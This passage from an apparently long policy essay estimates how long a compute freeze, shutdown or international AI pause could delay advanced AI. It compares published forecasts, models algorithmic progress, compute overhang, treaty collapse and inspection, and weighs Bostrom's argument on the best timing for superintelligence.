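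People who already expect advanced AI to take a while would most naturally reach these figures through a larger gap. Someone who accepts the Metaculus date of February 2033 would get a delay of about 22 years from a half-speed freeze in January 2027. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's dates would need a cut in compute or a ban on research to get the same delay.

Several moderate changes can also add up. With a gap of 10,000, permitted runs ten times smaller and s at 0.4, the wait is 26 years and the delay about 22. This may be the most plausible way to reach the Lightcone figure, since no single assumption has to be extreme.

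### More than 25 years from a shutdown

The figure of more than 25 years comes from the same exchange, in which another participant understood the Lightcone commenter to prefer a version of Plan S that would try to gain that much time. The commenter accepted the description and offered the compute-supply plan as an alternative. Nobody in the exchange calculated that a shutdown would hold for 25 years.

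People who want a pause of this length usually have a purpose for it. One hoped that genetic or other methods would make people more intelligent before they built superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations within 30 years was almost impossible. Another author thought that even a very stable shutdown should end in superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who prefers Plan S to Plan A and thinks Plan S "has a shot" but does not say how long it would last.

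Small, unmonitored clusters are one limit on how long a shutdown could delay advanced AI. A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need a 5,000-fold gain in efficiency to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. If chips stopped improving, keeping such a run out of reach for 25 years would require slowing algorithmic progress to less than 31% of its usual speed.

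If chips kept improving by 49% a year for the same money, the $500,000 that bought 16 H100s in 2025 would buy 5,000 times as much compute after 21 years. Algorithms wouldn't need to improve. A ban could still cover such clusters, but inspectors would have to find every one. A shutdown meant to last more than 25 years therefore has to stop chips from getting cheaper, which the version of Plan S with growing chip factories does not do. One commenter on *AI 2040* proposed shutting down the chipmaking machines that use deep and extreme ultraviolet light, and expected this to return new chips to roughly the level of 2005.

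A discovery like the one Byrnes predicts would get around these hardware limits. Governments would have to keep the chance of such a discovery below 2.7% a year to have even odds of preventing it for 25 years.

In another forum discussion, someone asked what could delay advanced AI by decades, short of a totalitarian state that banned general-purpose computers. The reply compared control of AI chips with control of nuclear weapons manufacturing. GPUs would need regular unlocking codes, which officials would generate with several secret keys kept in separate places. If a country seized a data centre, its chips would stop working once the codes ran out. Ordinary computers could stay as they are, since they have been good enough for most everyday purposes for years.

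The person who proposed this thought it would be more feasible if even a small step towards AGI took 10^27 FLOP. A commenter in a similar discussion assumed a much larger requirement, in which AI capable of doing research would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as a $100 billion system, or at least $10 trillion. Independent groups would be unable to afford that even with somewhat better methods. The commenter thought improvements were probably running out, and estimated that they had made the standard transformer only about five times better in total since its invention.

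For a group with $100 million to afford training that costs $10 trillion, the cost would have to fall 100,000-fold. If chips didn't get cheaper, this would take 10 years with algorithms improving at full speed and 42 years at quarter speed. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, it would take 8 and 17 years respectively. If chips didn't get cheaper and the remaining algorithmic improvements totaled less than 100,000-fold, the group could never afford the training. The prediction of decades therefore depends on training being expensive and on there being a limit to how much algorithms can improve, and neither is established.

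### Ten to twenty years after a deal fails

The proposal to destroy chip factories and lithography machines estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years after the deal collapsed. If the deal had lasted ten years, the total would be 20 to 30 years from the start of the pause. Reaching superintelligence would take longer still unless cutting-edge AI was already close to it.

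This estimate depends much more on how completely governments destroy the industry than on how fast algorithms improve. The author also hoped that governments would use the rebuilding period to revive the agreement, and thought a serious pause might last long enough for the great powers to become as friendly as France and Germany are now. These political hopes don't affect the technical estimate.

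### Shorter figures, and all of them side by side

Other participants in these discussions give much lower figures. In the discussion of data centres, one predicted that halting all CPU and GPU production worldwide would lengthen the time to advanced AI by a factor of 1.3 to 3, or no more than a few years, because they believed existing chips were enough to produce overwhelmingly superhuman AI, though perhaps with some odd weaknesses.

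In the worked example, a factor of 3 corresponds to a freeze with s of about 0.75. The factor of 1.3 is harder to explain, because a freeze multiplies the wait by 2.3 even with algorithms improving at full speed. Companies could lower the factor to 1.3 by moving nearly all their chips into one training run, as in the earlier OpenAI example.

A commenter on *AI 2040* warned that chips and software each usually improve 100- to 1,000-fold in a decade. After a five-year pause, a system that had cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million to $10 million. At those rates, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 5 to 7.5 years. But the commenter assumed that the pause would leave hardware and research uncontrolled and advancing at their usual speeds, which a strict pause would try to prevent.

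According to Mowshowitz, the strongest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon anyway. Someone who believes this can expect a wait of several decades with or without a pause. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey doesn't help to separate that wait from the delay a pause would add, because the institute asked only when AGI would arrive.

The table compares the main figures. An "aim" is a period that someone wants, or thinks safety requires, rather than a prediction of how long the limits would hold.

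| Who and when | Kind of pause | Endpoint | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Slower growth in compute | Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | 7-year delay | Model |
| MIRI, 2025 | US–China pause, not enforced elsewhere | A rival reaches the present frontier | A couple of years | Judgement |
| MIRI, 2025 | Full draft agreement | Safeguards in place | "Potentially decades" | Aim |
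| Forum participant, 2026 | Halt to chip production | Superhuman AI | 1.3 to 3 times the usual wait | Judgement |
| Habryka, 2026 | Compute freeze | Not stated | Quarter of usual speed | Rough calculation |
| AI Futures Project member, 2026 | Compute freeze from 2027 | Automated coder | 2039 instead of 2030 | Model |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Plan A | Superintelligence | 10-year delay | Aim |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Secret project during Plan A | TED-AI | About 13 years | Model |
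| Lightcone commenter, 2026 | Heavy limits on compute supply | Not stated | 15- to 30-year delay | Judgement |
| Commenter on *AI 2040*, 2026 | Dismantled chip industry | Cutting-edge AI again | 10 to 20 years after the deal ends | Judgement |
| Participant describing Plan S, 2026 | Full shutdown | Not stated | More than 25 years | Aim |
| Scenario author, 2026 | Stable shutdown | Superintelligence | 30 to 100 years | Aim |

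None of the figures above 20 years comes from a published model. The models can produce such figures with suitable inputs, as in the freeze with strong diminishing returns, but the people who gave the long estimates did not say they had used these models.

### One piece of evidence behind several figures

Three of the figures are also not independent of one another. The 2039 run, the secret-project forecast and the analysis of a tenfold cut all use the AI Futures Project's framework. One of its most important inputs is the group's survey-based estimate of how much research effort rises with experiment compute. If that estimate is wrong, all three results are wrong in the same direction.

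The match between the 2039 run and Habryka's guess is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence of how long advanced AI would take to arrive. Both results rest on someone's judgement of how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, and people who take part in the same discussions have probably influenced one another. The Lightcone commenter's longer estimate also depends on how compute affects algorithmic progress.

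Another participant in the *AI 2040* discussion said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. The likely source is the experiments by Gundlach's team, from which MIT FutureTech reported a figure of 91%. If a freeze removed 90% of algorithmic progress, the wait in the worked example would be 63 years, about twice the top of the Lightcone range. But the experiments measured how much the benefit of each method depends on scale, not how much compute researchers need to find the method.

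Whitfill and colleagues offer somewhat more independent support, but their test on two model families doesn't show how quickly researchers find better methods when compute stops growing. No government has frozen AI compute, so every figure in the table either relies on an indirect estimate of that speed or doesn't address it.

### What would bring the long figures below ten years

The combined example gives a delay of 22 years, and varying its assumptions shows which ones matter most for the Lightcone estimate. Removing the tenfold cut in permitted runs reduces the delay to 17 years. Raising s from 0.4 to just above 0.76 brings it below ten years, and AI systems that doubled the speed of research would have about the same effect. A much smaller gap would also bring the delay below ten years, but only if advanced AI were about a year away when the pause began.

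Under a shutdown, further progress would have to come from people or AI systems that the ban failed to reach. If they kept algorithms improving at half speed on a frozen stock of chips, the delay in the worked example would fall from more than 25 years to just under ten. A new kind of AI that needed little compute could end the delay at any time.

Hidden hardware would have the largest effect on the dismantling estimate. A country that had hidden 80,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP within a year of the deal's collapse, without first rebuilding any factories.

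In the AI Futures run, starting the freeze in 2029 instead of 2027 cuts the delay to superintelligence from at least 13 years to about four. A secret project during Plan A would take about five years instead of 13 if it had free access to public algorithms that kept improving at full speed.

Plan A's ten years could also shrink. By Forethought's figures, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. In the worked example, one year of normal progress is equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, so companies that left the deal in 2033 would have more than enough extra compute to make up the last year before superintelligence. The delay would then be about three years, plus the time needed to train the system.

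## What the uncertainty means for policy

Governments would have to decide on a pause without knowing how long it could hold back advanced AI. In the worked example, advanced AI arrives after 13 years of a compute freeze if algorithms keep improving at half their usual speed, 25 years at a quarter and 63 years at a tenth. If the three speeds are equally likely, the median wait is 25 years and the mean is 34, though none of the cases is close to 34.

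The slowest case raises the mean. If progress in that case ran at a twentieth of the usual speed instead of a tenth, the mean would rise to 55 years and the median would stay at 25. Averaging the three original speeds before calculating the wait would give 22 years. A government would learn more by asking how likely a freeze is to hold off advanced AI for as long as the government needs. On these assumptions, a freeze is sure to do so for ten years, with a two-in-three chance of 20 years and a one-in-three chance of 30.

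### How long an agreement might survive

These odds don't include the political risk that an agreement collapses. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 28% chance of lasting 25 years and an even chance of lasting about 13 and a half. The 5% is only an illustration, but the AI Futures Project guesses that Plan A's deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing before 2040, which is slightly more pessimistic at 6% or 7% a year.

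The table shows the average number of years before either political collapse or advanced AI ends the freeze.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | No risk of collapse | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Quarter | 25 | 22 | 14 |
| Tenth | 63 | 47 | 19 |

If the agreement has a 5% risk of collapsing each year, the slowest case lasts only twice as long as the fastest, compared with five times as long without that risk. Most of the longer pauses would end through political collapse before advanced AI arrived. Making the agreement more durable helps most when algorithmic progress slows a lot. Cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 1% adds 28 years in the bottom row and less than three in the top row.

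An agreement that collapses early can still delay advanced AI. Suppose a freeze fails after five years in which algorithms improved at half speed. The gap would have fallen from 1,000 to 64, and normal growth would close the rest in 1.7 years. Advanced AI would then arrive nearly four years later than it would have without the freeze. This assumes that companies have no stock of unused chips to draw on when the freeze ends.

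### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If governments banned only larger training runs, and compute kept growing fourfold a year, companies would have 1,000 times as much compute after five years. They could close the 64-fold gap with their first big training run. The delay would be a little over two years, plus training time.

Compute overhang has a larger proportional effect on short pauses. The next table shows the delay from a two-year pause in the worked example, with algorithms improving at half speed and companies free to use all their chips afterwards.

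| Growth in available compute during the pause | Delay to advanced AI |
|---|---|
| None | 19 months |
| Twofold a year | 12 months |
| Fourfold a year | 5 months |

The last figure may be too high, because companies could use the extra chips for experiments while they waited. If that kept algorithms improving at three-quarters of their usual speed, the delay would be less than three months.

An older reply to this worry is that a pause would also discourage chip production. In one online debate, a participant argued that demand from AI companies drives investment in chip design and factories, and doubted that this spending would keep growing through a ten-year pause. The participant also took chip shortages during the boom as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously. An opponent answered that the shortages might reflect physical limits on how fast factories can be built. Nvidia also sells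 graphics cards for games, and people would keep buying chips to run existing AI models.

Another forum analysis estimates the loss of demand. It assumes that a two-year pause starting in 2028 cuts spending on AI training by 90%, partly offset by greater use of existing models as computing gets cheaper. In this scenario, chip companies immediately lose 56% of their market value, and 2030 revenue in the fastest-growing part of the AI industry is $1.7 trillion instead of $3.8 trillion. The analyst describes some of the assumptions as fairly arbitrary, and share prices are an indirect guide to chip production. But a fall in demand could plausibly reduce growth in compute from fourfold to twofold a year, which would more than double the delay in the table. Investors would probably cut back less if they expected the pause to end on a known date.

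### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Plan A would deliberately create a large overhang, since it restrains software while compute grows. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's critique of the plan, worries mainly about what would happen if the plan collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times faster. Compute would grow 100-fold by 2033, making the explosion 25 times faster, and another 100-fold by 2040, making it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

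The figure of 600 is rough because the calculation multiplies by the fivefold estimate four times. The earlier analysis of a tenfold cut in compute had an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same range applied to increases in compute, the explosion in 2040 would be between 150 and 4,000 times faster. Even at 150 times faster, a year of progress would take two or three days.

A country that broke the deal could also immediately use every published algorithm the plan had forbidden. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try.

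Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that this is a problem. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that if the deal breaks down, data centres built after it should be destroyed so that the world returns roughly to its earlier position. Mowshowitz says the plan's answer relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction". As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each side could easily destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted permission.

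Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the cheating country could have copied its new model elsewhere. He worries most that the other country might decide not to retaliate. It would lose its own data centres, and both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would also have reason to hesitate because each country would keep its pre-deal quantity of chips in protected storage, so mutual destruction would increase the American advantage in compute from about two to one to ten to one.

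Davidson leans towards the reverse policy, in which governments stop compute from growing and let software improve slowly. If that proved too risky, they could add compute later, whereas persuading countries to destroy valuable data centres would be very hard. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. A small model that relies on advanced methods may also be harder to align than a large one that reasons in readable text. He isn't sure which policy is safer overall. For the reverse policy to last, governments would need firm control of algorithms, since a compute freeze that let algorithms improve at full speed would hold for only 6.3 years in the worked example.

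### Less time to answer a violation

Growing compute can also weaken an agreement that everyone obeys. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

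Suppose both countries pause and the follower later resumes in secret. The gap between their models hasn't changed, but the follower now has more compute, which in Gan's example doubles every six months. It needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to detect the cheating would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

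Faster detection costs money, and Gan uses a game to calculate when the cost becomes too high. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. Compared with a race, successful cheating is worth 2.2 and cooperation 1.5. To deter cheating, inspectors must detect it at a monthly rate of at least

m = ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

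where w is the number of months available to respond. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so m cannot exceed 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.9 months. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, after which the countries would no longer choose to cooperate.

The agreement lasts longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it. Gan assumes that this lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the limit moves to month 25.5.

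| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Responding takes an extra two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost as illustrations, and says that some of them aren't based on evidence. The results also change a great deal under the much higher risks of the AI Futures scenario behind the model. Racing is then so dangerous that, until safety research makes it less deadly, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation. With those risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the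 leader in the example would still reach TED-AI first after restarting on schedule.

The months in the table are therefore poor guides to how long a real treaty would last. The mechanism behind them is more believable. It depends on compute growing, so in Gan's model a compute freeze would keep the response time from shrinking.

### When more delay is worth having

How much the technical uncertainty matters depends on how long a pause people want. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today and sets future generations aside. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing, unless it killed everyone. Safety research lowers that risk while people wait, but some of them die in the meantime. The best wait in years is

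t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk is p, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people gain nothing by waiting. The table applies the formula to several values.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
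|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 5% | No wait | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls quickly, a short wait is enough. Most of these waits are shorter than the 13 years that a freeze lasts at half speed, so under this model it matters little whether a freeze would hold for 25 years or 63.

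Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system. He therefore favours rapid progress to that point followed by a pause of months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that people may see an early pause as pointless and be less willing to accept a later one when it matters.

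One reply is that future generations matter too. In earlier work, Bostrom found that counting them could justify even very long delays if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. He also accepts that better medicine could make longer waits attractive to people alive today.

A late pause would also be hard to maintain. Once someone has built the system, a compute freeze can no longer delay its arrival. Any further delay depends on the owner's restraint and on how soon rivals catch up, and Bostrom puts the leading company's current advantage at a few months. Scher and colleagues warn that verification might also have become impossible by then. The choice between an early and a late pause depends on whether safety research improves enough near the end to make up for having so little time.

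### A pause that becomes indefinite

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban. The people in charge might always have reasons to wait a little longer. In 2023, a critic of long pauses made a fuller version of this argument and gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI, with no fixed end date, for more than ten years beyond when it would otherwise have arrived.

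The critic cited Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause might likewise become permanent because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. Compute overhang would add to this risk, since governments that feared a sudden jump in capability would be reluctant to restart. The critic also argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually make a long ban unenforceable without a global police state.

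The critic also cites two moratoriums that ended fairly quickly, the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and a 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous. One commenter replied that supporting a pause adds little to the risk of a global police state, because countries would abandon the pause rather than accept one. Another said that governments could keep restrictions on dangerous systems while allowing particular kinds of AI that experts had found safe. Kokotajlo considers the lack of a fixed end date an advantage, because Plan A lets the pause continue if nobody has solved alignment.

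The same features that make a pause durable also make it hard to end. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, and reducing the yearly risk to 1% raises that to 61%. A government that wants the more durable agreement therefore has more reason to decide in advance how the pause would end.

### An extra year or two

Some supporters of slowing down want a delay much shorter than decades. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites Dario Amodei's 2026 argument that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for alignment research, interpretability and testing. One forum participant supports a pause of six months to two years even if it only postpones disaster, because eight billion people would have that much longer to enjoy life.

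Gan's second paper examines whether such a delay would be enough. It assumes that regulators limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and that development must finish before a rival catches up. In its example, the final model's risk would be 57 times the limit without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety. Development can take at most 30 months, which is the 18 it needs at full speed plus the 12 a rival needs to catch up with a halted leader. If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and regulators could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

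In this model, a company has four times as much compute after a year's delay. It can then repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. An overhang is therefore less dangerous if regulators can make companies use the extra compute this way.

The value of a second year of pause depends on what rivals do afterward. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 27% with a 12-month mutual pause. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7% if the first country to reach TED-AI can then make the world safe. If the follower instead continues its own risky development, the chance is 79%, almost the same as in a race.

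Other people doubt that two years would be enough. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research. The forum analyst who modelled a two-year pause also expected it to end with the problem unsolved.

A two-year pause would also delay advanced AI by only five to 19 months, as the table of short pauses showed. In the worked example, a freeze during which algorithms improved at half speed would have to last about two years and seven months to delay advanced AI by two years.

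### Rules that suit a wide range of outcomes

Starting a freeze early matters however fast algorithms improve. In the worked example, a freeze that begins in 2029 instead of 2027 loses 72% of its length, whether algorithms improve at half their usual speed or a tenth. Governments that fear acting too soon could first build the parts that take longest to set up, such as registers of chips and teams of inspectors, and agree in advance on what would trigger the freeze. They could also impose a low cap on training runs, which loses much less from a late start.

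Any cap needs regular revision as algorithms improve, but the estimates of progress are too far apart for governments to fix a timetable now. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap reviewed yearly becomes three times too loose between reviews. At the catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, even a cap reviewed every six months becomes four times too loose. A cap that fell automatically at a cautious rate, and that the parties could raise when measurements showed slower progress, would be safer than one that needed a new agreement for every reduction.

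Review dates could also guard against a pause that nobody knows how to end. If the pause expired on a fixed date, companies would stockpile chips for the restart, but if ending it required every party's agreement, one country could prolong it indefinitely. Governments could instead publish the safety evidence they would need to end the pause, and vote at set dates on whether the evidence is sufficient. They could then relax the limits in stages. After a pause with a large overhang, for example, they might let the largest training run grow fourfold a year, as it did before the pause, instead of allowing companies to use all their chips at once.

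Gan's model suggests that inspection standards should change on the same dates. If compute is still growing, inspectors need to detect violations faster each year. Governments could test the inspectors by hiding a few chips or starting an unannounced training run, then recording how long detection takes.

A pause would also give researchers their first direct evidence of how fast algorithms improve without more compute. Each year, an official laboratory could train a model with the best available methods and the same amount of compute, then estimate how much compute the original methods would have needed to match it. After two years, the original methods would need three times as much compute if algorithms were improving at half speed, 1.7 times as much at a quarter and 1.2 times as much at a tenth. The test would have to continue because progress slows in the formal models as a freeze goes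 on. Repeating it with models of several sizes would show whether new methods still depended on scale.

The laboratory would need to test data and reasoning methods as well as text prediction, and to record how much of the research AI systems had done. A rise in the yearly saving during a freeze would be an early sign that AI systems were speeding up research, and would give governments reason to restrict how people use existing models without waiting for the next scheduled review.
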